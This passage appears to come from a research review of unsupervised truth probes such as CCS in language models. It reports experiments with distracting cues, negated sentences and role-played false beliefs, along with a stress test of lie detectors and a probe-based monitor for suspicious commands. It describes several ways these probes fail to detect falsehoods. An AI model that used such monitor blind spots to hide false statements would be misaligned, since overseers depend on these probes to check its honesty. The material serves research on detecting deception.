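The second experiment replaced the random word with an opinion. Each prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then gave a review, followed by "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, and then "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". On Chinchilla, the unsupervised probes accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment. This time the CCS probes didn't split into two groups. A single mention of Alice's opinion was enough to produce this effect in Chinchilla and T5-11B, while T5-FLAN-XXL needed several repetitions.

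The probes may have found Alice's beliefs, but the researchers say in a footnote that the results fit equally well if the probes only detect whether the two instances of "positive" or "negative" match. If o is Alice's opinion, coded as +1 or −1, then a · o is +1 exactly when the words are the same. A probe for "Alice would agree with this" and a probe for "the same word appears twice" therefore give identical scores on every text in the experiment, and the second doesn't require the model to represent Alice. The introduction to the prompt also made her opinion the best guide to the next word, since everyone copies her.

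A prompt used to test a single fact shouldn't contain an answer. Given "A guidebook places Lyon in Canada. Is Lyon in Canada? Yes", a probe may respond to whether the final word agrees with the guidebook. It could do this even for a city that never appeared in the model's training data.

The third experiment avoided the matching problem by leaving Alice's opinion unstated. The model read three worked examples of topic classification and then a new text with two possible topics. In the altered version, Alice chose the correct topic except when it was "company", which she avoided because she opposed capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. The researchers used only the other half to decide which end of each direction was "true", so a probe that matched Alice's answers would be wrong on the company texts. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes matched her answers, while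 the other unsupervised methods usually gave the actual topic.

Even here, what counts as a wrong answer is debatable. The text ended with 'Alice says "Choice 1"' or 'Alice says "Choice 2"'. When the topic is a company, Alice gives the wrong topic, but a sentence that accurately reports her answer is still true. A probe that followed Alice could therefore be tracking whether the sentence is true, although it would fail as a test of whether the model can recognise a company.

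Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce this result on three smaller models. With Mistral-7B, most CCS probes were highly accurate in every condition, and none consistently matched Alice's opinion on companies. The researchers think the most likely reason is that Chinchilla is ten times larger. But the models' own answers did shift towards Alice's opinion. On texts about companies, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 96 to 39 per cent when the prompt described her politics, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 97 to 17 per cent.

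The failed replication is therefore rather favorable to CCS. The probes recovered the right topic even though the model's own answers were mostly wrong, which is what Burns and colleagues had hoped to show with their absurd prefix. We learn little from this about stored facts, however, because the texts themselves describe their topics.

### Three ways of asking the same questions

The fourth experiment varied the wording of the prompt instead of adding a distraction. The researchers took questions from TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions, and asked the model whether a given answer was true or false. In one version of the prompt, they also told the model to take the question literally, research it carefully and avoid myths. In another, they attributed these instructions to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, accuracy was lowest without the instructions, especially for principal component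 analysis and k-means. The differences were less systematic on the other models, and accuracy on T5-11B was mostly at chance.

Laurito and colleagues found many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous, and their own results on it varied too much to support a conclusion. They obtained a clearer pattern on CommonClaim, another set of true and false statements. These are the accuracies for Mistral-7B, in per cent:

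| Method | Plain | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| Principal component analysis | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| Supervised probe | 81 | 81 | 81 |

The researchers suggest that the prompt changes the quality of the knowledge the probe finds, for example when the model simulates an expert. But the supervised probe did equally well with all three prompts. A simpler explanation is that the activations separate true from false equally well with each prompt, and the instructions make that separation more prominent.

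On either explanation, adding a sentence of instructions to the prompt could change the CCS answer about Lyon without changing the model's weights. A wrong or uncertain answer with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the fact. A tester could pick the prompt with the highest accuracy, but measuring accuracy requires labels, which unsupervised probing was supposed to avoid.

The last experiment compared the answers of CCS and principal component analysis question by question. If two methods are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their errors independently, they agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of questions. In every case, the two methods agreed more often than they would if their errors were independent. Farquhar and colleagues take this as support for the view that the consistency requirement does little. That seems right, but this is a weak test,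 because two methods that both measured a model's knowledge would also share errors wherever the model was wrong. The agreement suggests that the methods find much the same feature, but it doesn't show which one.

### Could researchers list every truth-like feature?

Burns accepts that CCS might find something other than what a model believes, but he expects few alternatives. A model might consistently represent whether a claim is true and whether a human would call it true, but representing what one particular celebrity thinks of every sentence would be of little use. If there are only a few such features, researchers could collect all those with the right logical structure and tell them apart with a few further tests. For example, on a question that no human can answer, a feature for human opinion should give a score near 0.5, while a feature for the model's own conclusion could still give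 a score near 0 or 1.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Text on the internet comes from people with different politics, cultures and superstitions, and a model that represents their beliefs can predict their writing better. Such beliefs also tend to be consistent. Someone who thinks the Earth is flat, for example, will deny that it is round. More logical tests would probably exclude "Banana" but could leave many sets of human beliefs on the list. The researchers call this speculation, and the experiment with Alice's stated opinion supports it only weakly because of the matching problem. Neither side has counted such features in a real model.

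The disagreement matters less for testing whether a model has absorbed the location of Lyon than for testing whether it "believes" a disputed claim. People who know of Lyon agree about where it is, and the model must have learned their opinion from somewhere, so a feature for popular opinion would do nearly as well as a feature for truth. On a disputed claim, the two features can give opposite answers.

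### Removing the distraction first

Laurito and colleagues developed cluster normalisation to remove distractions like "Banana" before fitting the probe. They first average the two activations of each contrast pair, which cancels whatever differs in sign between them and keeps what they share, including the random word. They then group similar pairs by these averages, using an algorithm that doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. Within each cluster, they normalise the "positive" and "negative" activations separately, subtracting each group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

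In a cluster of "Banana" reviews, r is always +1, so the distracting pattern a · r equals a. It is +1 for every "positive" text and −1 for every "negative" one, so subtracting each group's mean removes it. The pattern a · s remains because the cluster contains both favourable and unfavourable reviews.

The method helped considerably with random words on Mistral-7B, but its effect on Alice's stated opinion depended on the type of probe:

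| Distraction | Probe | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random word | Principal component analysis | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's opinion | Principal component analysis | 68 | 69 | 85 |

These are percentage accuracies on sentiment for held-out reviews. Cluster normalisation usually helped across six models, though it made the probes worse on Phi-2 when the prompt contained Alice's opinion. With ordinary normalisation, most CCS probes for Mistral-7B were near chance on sentiment, but only a few had learned Alice's opinion. A distraction can evidently make a probe inaccurate without the probe learning the distraction instead. Cluster normalisation made almost no difference for the three prompts, where there was no separate distraction to remove.

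The method works only if the average of each pair's activations contains no information about the right answer. Laurito and colleagues say this seems to hold in practice but may need further investigation. Both "Is Lyon in France? Yes" and "Is Lyon in France? No" contain the question, so if the model computes the answer before processing the last word, that answer may be present in both activations and therefore in their average. The algorithm could then put all the questions whose right answer is "Yes" into one cluster, and the normalisation would delete the signal the researcher was looking for. The distraction also has to be strong enough to form clusters, and each cluster has to include both questions whose right answer is "Yes" and questions whose right answer is "No".

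### Competing cues on Llama 3.1

Canavan and colleagues tested less artificial distractions in February 2026. They gave the version of Llama 3.1 8B without chat training school maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The task was to identify the correct one. In one version, the prompt included a professor's answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. In another, one solution had extra punctuation, and in a third, one solution was in the past or future tense.

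Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when the professor's answer was present. Most stayed within five points of their usual accuracy when the punctuation was altered, and within two when the tense was altered. These methods included several that use the model's outputs instead of its activations, so the problem isn't specific to probes. Cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve on ordinary normalisation when the professor was present.

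The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion affects accuracy more because it is more salient to the model. They don't measure salience separately from its effect on accuracy, so the explanation is nearly circular. Another possible reason is that a professor's answer to a maths problem is usually good evidence, so a model trained on human text could reasonably give it weight, even though the experimenters had made it uninformative.

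The most relevant test for factual knowledge used LIAR, a collection of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement has one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. With a prompt about political leaning, all the methods tracked political leaning. With a prompt about factual correctness, nearly all of them still agreed more with the political labels than with the correctness labels. Only combinations of many principal components avoided this, and they didn't do so reliably on other tasks. On a set of online comments, most methods likewise tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, even with a prompt about sexual explicitness.

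Missing information may explain part of the result on political statements. The wording often shows whether a statement is left-wing, while checking it requires facts that a model with 8 billion parameters may not have. The method would still be a problem for someone testing a single fact. If the model lacks the fact, the score should be uncertain, but these methods tended to measure a different property instead. A score of "true" for a claim about what a politician did in office could just mean that the claim sounds left-wing, and a tester without labels would have no way of noticing.

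### Training sets with only true or only false claims

Researchers usually don't know how many claims in an unlabelled set are true. If all of them are true, or all are false, subtracting the group averages should remove the difference between true and false. Yet when Canavan and colleagues trained CCS on maths solutions that were either all correct or all incorrect, it did worse than usual only after training on the correct ones. Principal component analysis showed the same pattern.

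The researchers don't explain the asymmetry. Llama had to judge each solution without working through the problem, so it may have taken many incorrect solutions for correct ones. Its activations would then have contained both kinds of judgement even on the set of incorrect solutions. Comparing the model's own answers on the two training sets could test this.

A second test was closer to how people might use such a method. The researchers took sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a dummy malicious file, and asked the models whether each sequence was suspicious. When 99 or 100 per cent of the training sequences were safe, no purely unsupervised method had an AUROC above 0.75 on either the 8-billion- or the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A probe fitted to labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model,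 but only 0.67 on the smaller one. In the shorter *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) add that performance was already low with balanced data. They attribute this to salient features other than truth, such as answer length.

It is easy to use too many true or too many false statements when testing specific facts. A list copied from an encyclopedia is almost entirely true, so subtracting the averages could remove most of the signal. The tester can fix this for Lyon by replacing France with another country in half of the statements. But this requires knowing which statements are true, so it is harder with information the tester can't check.

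### Confident scores for questions without a factual answer

The figure of less than 60 per cent that Canavan and colleagues reported for their mixture of maths solutions and political value judgements comes from a measure they call relative confidence:

½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²]

G is the set of scores for the maths solutions, P is the set for the political claims, Var is the variance and μ is the mean. The measure is 100 per cent if every political claim gets the same score and that score equals the mean for maths. It can be well below 50 per cent for a method that separates the two topics. For example, if each set has a variance of 1 and the means are 4 apart, the measure is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 4), or 10 per cent.

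CCS failed by separating the topics. Theorem 1 allows this because whether a question is about maths is a yes-or-no property like any other. In another method, the model repeatedly labelled examples, and each round's labels were used as examples for the next. This method failed in a way that would be harder to notice. According to Canavan and colleagues, it ended up classifying all politically liberal answers as correct, but it could still distinguish correct maths solutions from incorrect ones.

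In a mixed set of questions, an extreme score for "Lyon is in France" might therefore indicate only that the statement is about geography. A tester can check for this by adding statements about invented cities and claims such as "Lyon is the most beautiful city in France". If these also get extreme scores, the extreme score for "Lyon is in France" is not evidence that the model holds that fact.

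## Statements about cities, negation and the number of truth directions

In most of the question sets that Burns and colleagues used, the model reads a text that contains the answer. By contrast, a model has to recall something about Lyon to tell that "The city of Lyon is in France" is true. On sentences like this, CCS was 99 per cent accurate in Llama-2-7b, an open model from 2023. This is good evidence that an unsupervised probe can respond to recalled facts. But a true sentence of this form also names the country that the model associates with the city, and the probe could be responding to that instead. Adding "not" makes the sentence false without changing the country it names, and many probes fail on these negated sentences.

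### The cities dataset

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, filled the template "The city of [city] is in [country]" from a list of world cities. They kept cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants in widely recognised countries, and dropped city-states and names shared by two listed cities. Each city appears once with the right country and once with a wrong one. A given country, such as China, appears in about as many false sentences as true ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, count 1,496 sentences, two for each of 748 cities.

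True sentences in this dataset are also more probable as text, with a correlation of 0.85 between a sentence's truth and the log-probability LLaMA-2-70B gives it. For versions with "not", the correlation is −0.63, because the model still ranks "France" above other countries after "The city of Paris is not in". To check whether probes only detect probable text, Marks and Tegmark fitted some to non-factual passages ending in a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did well on some sets where true statements are more probable, but worse than chance on sets where they are less probable. The activations therefore contain information about truth beyond the plausibility of the text.

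The same researchers tested which positions in the sentence carry this information. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from a prompt that named Toronto instead, which makes the statement true. Replacing the activations at the end of the statement and at its full stop pushed the model towards "TRUE". This supports the usual practice of probing the final token, although in the 70-billion-parameter model the pattern held for cities but not for Spanish translations.

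They also shifted activations along a direction that CCS had found from city sentences and their negations, while the model judged Spanish translations. In the 70-billion-parameter model, this moved the verdict on false translations 55 per cent of the way to the usual verdict on true ones, and the verdict on true translations 96 per cent of the way to the usual verdict on false ones. So the model can use what the probe finds, at least when prompted for a verdict. But a direction taken from the likely and unlikely endings moved the verdict on false translations 68 per cent of the way, even though probes fitted to those endings were poor at sorting true from false, so an effect on the verdict doesn't show that a direction represents truth.

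### CCS on cities and on other question sets

Schouten and Bloem fitted CCS to nine question sets, using layer 16 of Llama-2-7b and 30 random starting points for each. They took activations either at the answer, such as "France", or at the full stop after it. These are some of the mean accuracies in per cent, with the standard deviation across starting points:

| Question set | What the model has to judge | At the answer | At the full stop |
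|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Which country a city is in | 99 ± 0 | 99 ± 0 |
| Spanish translations | What a word means | 99 ± 0 | 100 ± 1 |
| Amazon | Whether a review is positive | 93 ± 0 | 93 ± 0 |
| SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 71 ± 14 | 85 ± 6 |
| COPA | Which cause or effect is likelier | 59 ± 6 | 48 ± 2 |
| RTE | Whether a passage implies a claim | 54 ± 6 | 54 ± 7 |

Some of these averages hide large differences between runs. In a comparison with other methods, CCS's accuracy on SNLI at the answer ranged from 49 to 90 per cent, depending only on the starting weights.

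CCS was most accurate on facts the model had to recall and near chance on RTE, where the passage determines the answer. This may be because the city sentences share a template and differ little except in the names, whereas RTE passages vary in many ways. The model may also be bad at judging whether a passage implies a claim. Either way, CCS can work on recalled facts, but its accuracy on one kind of question is a poor predictor of its accuracy on another.

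### Why the confidence term helps

To find out why some runs fail, Schouten and Bloem refitted the probe with one part of the loss at a time. On cities, accuracy at the answer was 98 per cent with the confidence term alone and 70 per cent with the consistency term alone. On film reviews from IMDB, it was 81 per cent with the confidence term, 60 per cent with the consistency term and 87 per cent with the full loss. The confidence term, whose stated purpose was to stop the probe from scoring everything 0.5, contributes more than the consistency term, which was meant to capture the logic of truth.

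The confidence term appears to do more than prevent the probe from scoring everything 0.5. A linear probe without a constant does this if its weights are zero or if they point in a direction along which the activations don't vary. Schouten and Bloem ruled out both cases by fixing the length of the weights and removing the directions without variation, but with the consistency term alone, accuracy on cities was still only 67 per cent.

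The confidence term pushes the probe towards a direction along which activations are spread out, because if the weights have a fixed length, a score near 0 or 1 requires an activation far from zero along the probe's direction. On IMDB, the directions found with the confidence term alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the direction of greatest variation. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, and two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a similarity with a magnitude of about 0.02.

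This helps because the consistency term is easy to satisfy along directions where the activations vary little. Suppose the halves of the Lyon pair are at 0.01 and 0.02 along some direction. Both are on the same side of zero, so the direction doesn't represent them as opposites. But their scores are 0.5025 and 0.505, which add up to almost 1, so the consistency loss is only about 0.00006. Along a better direction, the halves are at 2 and −1.5. Their scores are 0.88 and 0.18, and the loss is 0.004, about 70 times higher.

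Schouten and Bloem conclude that a probe should measure consistency relative to how spread out the activations are. If s₊ and s₋ are the positions of the two halves, one can use the ratio

(s₊ + s₋)² / (s₊² + s₋²)

which is 0 for exact opposites and 2 for identical positions. It is 1.8 in the first example and 0.04 in the second, so it favours the right direction. The confidence term has a similar effect, but it always favours high variation, even when the property of interest isn't very prominent.

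### An eigenvalue problem instead of random starts

Relative consistency also has an exact solution. One can subtract the total spread from the squared sum instead of dividing by it:

(s₊ + s₋)² − (s₊² + s₋²) = 2 · s₊ · s₋

The best direction makes the average of this product as negative as possible. To find it, put the centred activations of the two halves into matrices X₊ and X₋, with one row per pair, and solve

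(X₊ᵀX₋ + X₋ᵀX₊) v = λv

The solutions v, called eigenvectors, are directions at right angles to each other. Each has an eigenvalue λ that shows how strongly the halves of the pairs take opposite positions along it, with the most negative value marking the strongest opposition. The method has no random starts, so the same data always give the same answer. On the sets where CCS was reliable, this method and a version based on the ratio were almost exactly as accurate as CCS. On the less reliable sets, their accuracy was generally between that of the best and worst CCS runs.

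Principal component analysis can pick the wrong direction because it maximises the variance of the difference between the halves, which can be large just because each half varies a lot. Suppose the halves are unrelated along one direction, where each has a variance of 9, and exact opposites along another, where each has a variance of 4. Their difference has a variance of 18 along the first direction and 16 along the second, so principal component analysis picks the first, while the eigenvalue method picks the second. Something like this seems to happen with city sentences. At the full stop, the first principal component was 51 per cent accurate, the second was 97 per cent accurate, and the eigenvalue method was 99 per cent accurate. The two older methods performed almost equally well in the original tests of CCS, but they aren't interchangeable here.

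### A direction for sentiment in COPA

If the halves of each pair differ in only one property, and the model represents that property along one direction, one eigenvalue should stand out. For Amazon reviews, the first eigenvalue was clearly larger in magnitude than the rest. The magnitudes were much more even for SNLI, and they were generally more even on the datasets where CCS was unreliable. Similar magnitudes are therefore a sign that the pairs may differ in more than one way.

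On COPA, the first direction reflected whether an answer was pleasant more than whether it was right. Changing the answer to an item changes both. One item reads "The host served dinner to his guests" and asks which effect is more likely, that the guests were gracious or that they went hungry. Schouten and Bloem looked at the items with the most extreme positions along the first direction. Answers describing something bad were at one end (the hungry guests were at 3.2) and answers describing something good were at the other (the gracious guests were at −2.3). The second direction predicted the right answer 70 per cent of the time, slightly more than the best CCS run, which reached 68 per cent.

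The researchers conclude that the model probably did not cause the poor CCS result. That seems right, but they needed labels to find out that the second direction was the useful one. A tester without labels would learn from the eigenvalues that there are several candidate directions, and would then have to read examples and guess what each one means.

One dominant eigenvalue is also weak evidence, because a prominent enough added word, such as "Banana", could produce one. The method also can't separate properties that always change together. In the pair "Lyon is in France" and "Lyon is in Canada", only the first sentence is true, and only the first names the country associated with Lyon, so a single direction could reflect either property.

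### Failures on sentences with "not"

*Still no lie detector for language models* tested whether probes for truth still work when a statement is negated, as when "The earth orbits the sun" becomes "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Its supervised probes, small neural networks trained on activations of LLaMA 30b, were 81 to 83 per cent accurate on scientific facts that were not in their training data. They were 37 to 41 per cent accurate on negated versions of those facts, worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53 to 60 per cent.

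The paper also applied CCS to sentences paired with their negations. The probes reached a very low loss, but their accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent. They had mostly learned which sentence contained the negation. In the last layer, the average score was 0.97 for plain sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, although only about half of each group was true.

Subtracting the group averages should have prevented this, because it gives a linear probe's weighted sum the same average for both groups, so the probe could hardly produce such a gap. But the reported probes had a hidden layer of 100 units, which can pick up differences other than the average. The researchers say their other variants also did little better than chance, so the hidden layer probably isn't the full explanation. They also used only the last layers of the model, where Roger found CCS less reliable, and their sentences were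 more varied than the city template. The result shows only that CCS can fail on simple facts.

### Two directions or three?

Bürger and colleagues explain the negation failures with two directions. In their model, an activation is approximately

h ≈ μ + τ · t_G + τ · p · t_P

where μ is the average for the topic and type of sentence, τ is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for a plain sentence and −1 for one with "not". The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in plain sentences and the other way in negated ones. In Llama-3-8B, the general direction had an AUROC of 0.98 on a mixture of plain and negated statements from six topics. They found it with labels, so this doesn't show that an unsupervised method would find it.

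For city sentences, the product τ · p has a simple meaning:

| Sentence | True (τ) | Has "not" | τ · p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon is in France | +1 | no | +1 |
| Lyon is in Canada | −1 | no | −1 |
| Lyon is not in France | −1 | yes | +1 |
| Lyon is not in Canada | +1 | yes | −1 |

The last column is +1 exactly when the sentence mentions France. The polarity-sensitive direction therefore tracks whether the sentence mentions the right country, regardless of what it claims about that country. Marks and Tegmark similarly proposed that models might represent "close association", such as that between Beijing and China.

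A probe fitted only to plain sentences finds a mixture of the two directions. If the directions are at right angles and have lengths g and q, the dot product with their sum is g² + q² for a true plain sentence and g² − q² for a true negated one. The probe therefore classes true negated sentences as false when q is larger than g, and can't separate them from false negated sentences when the lengths are equal.

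This fits what Poulis and colleagues found across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38 per cent of the truth-related variation and the general one for about 10 per cent. Layer 7 is among the layers where their city probes gave reversed results on negated sentences. At layer 12, the shares were about 33 per cent each. In the middle layers, the general direction became dominant and the probes worked on negated sentences too. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two directions Bürger and colleagues found at layer 12 reflect a stage in the model's processing. Marks and Tegmark saw a similar sequence in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for plain and negated city sentences were first opposite, then at right angles, and finally aligned.

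In 2025, Schouten and Bloem replicated the separation of truth and polarity by applying the eigenvalue method to all four versions of each city sentence. The first direction separated true from false sentences, the second separated right from wrong countries, and the third separated plain from negated sentences. These results are closer to those of Bürger and colleagues than the different number of directions suggests, because that team subtracted separate averages for plain and negated sentences, which removes the third direction. Four group averages can differ from their common average in at most three independent ways, so the comparison could not have found a fourth direction.

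The choice of contrast pairs determines which of these signals CCS can use. "Lyon is in France" and "Lyon is not in France" name the same country, so the second signal, whether the country is the right one, is the same in both halves. If one half names France and the other Canada, both signals change together. Marks and Tegmark used pairs of the first kind for CCS. Schouten and Bloem don't specify how they paired the sentences behind their 99 per cent, so that figure alone doesn't show which signal the probe used.

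Bao and colleagues attribute the negation failures to the models. They fitted supervised probes to plain statements on six topics and tested them on the negated ones. The probes failed on every topic in Llama-2-7B but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5, the chance level, as success and used only one layer per model. Schouten and Bloem found a truth direction that holds under negation in Llama-2-7b, at least for cities, so the failure there may come from the layer or from fitting only to plain statements. If LLaMA 30b behaves like the newer models, the choice of layer doesn't explain the failures in *Still no lie detector*, because they occurred in the last layers, where the directions should have aligned. Model capability may well matter too.

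The right-country signal is useful evidence if the only question is whether a model holds Lyon's location. A model that consistently reacts differently to France than to other countries after "Lyon" must hold some information connecting Lyon with France. That information could be a looser association than location, though. French text often mentions Algiers together with France, so a signal based on association alone might classify "Algiers is in France" as true.

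It is doubtful even that "true" and "false" are opposite ends of one direction. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found separate directions for "is true" and "is false" that, averaged over 16 models, were not exact opposites. This may be partly because both directions also have to exclude a third category, statements that are neither true nor false. The result still suggests that these statements don't simply lie halfway between true and false ones.

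### Context, instructions and counting

A truth direction can also change with the text around the claim. Poulis and colleagues cite earlier work in which placing a premise before a claim changed the probe's output for that claim. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses, which humans reviewed. Many of the eight probes they tested from earlier work failed to flag the falsehoods, particularly when the right and wrong answers came from the same character. If a prompt asks for a character who thinks Lyon is in Canada, a probe could score the answer "Canada" as true even though what the model has stored hasn't changed.

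Asking the model for a judgement also changes the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues compared the plain sentence with a prompt that began "Is the following correct?" and ended "Answer:". For simple city facts, the probes from the two prompts were almost at right angles in early and middle layers, and a probe fitted to one kind of prompt did much worse on the other in some layers. Probes from differently worded instructions resembled each other, so the exact wording seems to matter less than whether the prompt asks for a judgement at all. This is relevant to Burns and colleagues' condition that the model must actively evaluate the input. Testers who get a poor result from plain sentences could ask the model to judge them before concluding that it lacks the fact.

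The clearest limit appears when statements require the model to count facts. Poulis and colleagues built harder statements from the same cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." At layer 25, a probe fitted to single-city sentences worked on negated sentences and on two facts joined by "and", but did much worse on counting. Fitting a probe to two-city lists didn't help. Its AUROC on five-city lists was 0.57, compared with 0.82 for a probe fitted to five-city lists. Performance began to fall once the lists had three cities. With only two, a model can manage by checking each one.

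Since the statements use the same cities, judging them takes no knowledge of additional places. The probes lose accuracy when the model has to count. A probe's failure on a claim like "Lyon is one of three French cities on this list" is therefore very weak evidence that the model lacks knowledge of Lyon's location. Longer lists also make the sentences longer, and Poulis and colleagues couldn't rule out sentence length as part of the cause. They tested only supervised probes on models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so larger models may do better.

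### Large cities and obscure ones

Neither Marks and Tegmark nor Schouten and Bloem break accuracy down by how well known a city is. Marks and Tegmark chose statements that their models were very likely to understand, because they wanted to study how models represent truth rather than how much they know. The 99 per cent accuracy is therefore a result about large cities in familiar countries.

Even among those cities, there may be some the model has never learned, despite the high average accuracy. A probe that is always right about 98 per cent of the 748 cities and guesses on the other 15 or so has an expected accuracy of 99 per cent. The average is almost no evidence of what the model knows about towns below the cut-off.

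The choice of wrong countries also makes the test easier than it looks. They are drawn with the same frequencies as the right ones, so countries with many large cities appear in many of the false sentences. The spelling of a city's name is often enough to rule out a distant country, and this would work even for a village the model had never come across. A better test would include small towns, use neighbouring countries as the wrong answers, and compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the spelling of the names. If the probe stayed accurate where the spelling classifier failed, that would be evidence that the model recalls facts about obscure places.

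A drop in accuracy on small towns would be harder to interpret. The model might not have learned where the towns are, or it might have learned their locations without separating true and false statements in its activations, which a probe needs. The toy model in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* was in this second state early in its training.

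## Facts stored without a separation of true from false

A network can complete nearly every fact in its training text while a linear probe finds no difference between its activations for true and false statements. Researchers at New York University and the Flatiron Institute built such a network for *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, training it on artificial text in which they controlled every fact. Conversely, a probe can sort statements accurately in a network that has never seen any text.

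### A small network that memorises first

Each training text has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. Written as words, a text might read "Lyon France Toronto Canada". There are 512 subjects and 512 attributes, and each subject has one right attribute. In 99 per cent of the texts, both attributes are right. In the rest, both are random, as in "Lyon Canada Toronto Peru", so a wrong first attribute signals that the second will be random too. The network has a single layer, with one attention step and no feed-forward network.

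The network can lower its prediction error in two ways. If it knows nothing, guessing one attribute out of 512 costs 9 bits, and memorising the right attributes saves almost all of that. Noticing whether the first attribute is right saves a little more, because the network can then stop expecting "Canada" after "Lyon Canada Toronto". If a share ρ of the texts is true and there are many attributes, the extra saving is

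H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

Knowing whether a text is true provides 1 bit of information when half the texts are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99 per cent are. The network therefore gains about a hundred times more from storing the facts than from distinguishing true texts from false ones, which probably helps explain why it learned the facts first.

Within 1,000 batches of 128 texts, the network gave the right attribute in over 99 per cent of the true texts. It also predicted the right second attribute when the first was wrong. The researchers fitted a supervised probe throughout training, and a truth direction appeared abruptly only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts. At about the same time, the network began to predict the right second attribute less confidently after a wrong first one.

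For about 6,500 batches, the network had nearly all the facts stored, yet even a probe trained with labels could not find a clear truth direction. The researchers did not try CCS, but it would have had no clear direction to find. So a truth probe can fail even when the network has stored the fact.

The truth direction appeared later when more of the texts were true. It still appeared when 99.9 per cent of them were true, but not when all of them were. In that case the network learned to attend only to the current subject, which is enough when every text is true. A simpler version with fixed attention developed a truth direction from true texts alone. So separating true from false depends partly on whether the network combines the subject and the attribute.

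### How a comparison becomes a direction

To see the computation itself, the researchers gave every word its own coordinate and made the network attend equally to all the tokens so far. Pretend that Lyon is the only city in France and Toronto the only one in Canada. After training, reading "Lyon" adds something to the coordinate for France and subtracts from the one for Lyon. Reading "France" does the reverse:

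Lyon → France − Lyon

France → Lyon − France

The two contributions cancel when the country in the text is the one that the network recalled. After "Lyon Canada", the countries differ, so the contributions sum to France − Lyon + Toronto − Canada.

A linear probe can't use this difference yet. At this stage the activation is a sum of one part from the city and one part from the country, so the probe's score is also a sum, c(city) + k(country). Suppose it puts both true sentences above the threshold and both false ones below it. The true sentences have the total score

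c(Lyon) + k(France) + c(Toronto) + k(Canada)

and the false ones, Lyon with Canada and Toronto with France, have exactly the same total. The true total would have to be higher than the false one, so no such probe exists.

The next step, layer normalisation, makes the probe possible by dividing the activation by its length. If every contribution above has size 1, attention halves it to ½ because it averages over two tokens. The activation at the country also contains a marker for the word itself and one for its position, each of size 1. The squared length is therefore 1 + 1 = 2 for the true sentence and 1 + 1 + 4 × ¼ = 3 for the false one. Dividing by the length scales the position marker to 1/√2, or 0.71, in the true sentence and 1/√3, or 0.58, in the false one, so a probe that reads only this marker can now separate them. The same division makes the network's next prediction sharper after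 a true statement than after a false one.

"True" here means that the attribute in the text matches the one that usually followed the subject in training. If most of the training text had placed Lyon in Canada, a sentence saying so would be on the "true" side.

When the network could learn where to attend, the separation of true from false was much stronger at the second subject than at the first attribute. In four out of five runs of a three-layer version, the network made the comparison at the first attribute and copied the result forward. Most researchers take the activation at the end of a single statement, so they could miss a separation that appears only when the next statement begins.

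### From artificial text to real models

The explanation requires true statements to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. To test this, the researchers used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each mention of an event was certain to be true or false. About 2.1 per cent of the mentions were certainly false. Two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if false mentions were spread at random.

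This is fairly weak support, because labels of this kind generally record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a strike was called off would contain a "false" event without making a false claim. The clustering could therefore come from articles about cancelled plans as well as from unreliable writers.

Researchers also trained small transformers on English sentences about one relation, such as where people work, pairing true sentences with true ones and false with false. Like the artificial-text network, these models learned the facts first and later developed a nearly perfect linear separation of true from false. In Llama-3-8B, the right answer to a factual sentence was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding a truth direction to the activations tended to raise that probability again. This suggests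 that the model uses the apparent truth of earlier text to predict what follows.

The researchers also looked at saved versions of Pythia-6.9B, an open model trained on ordinary text:

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | AUROC of the truth probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

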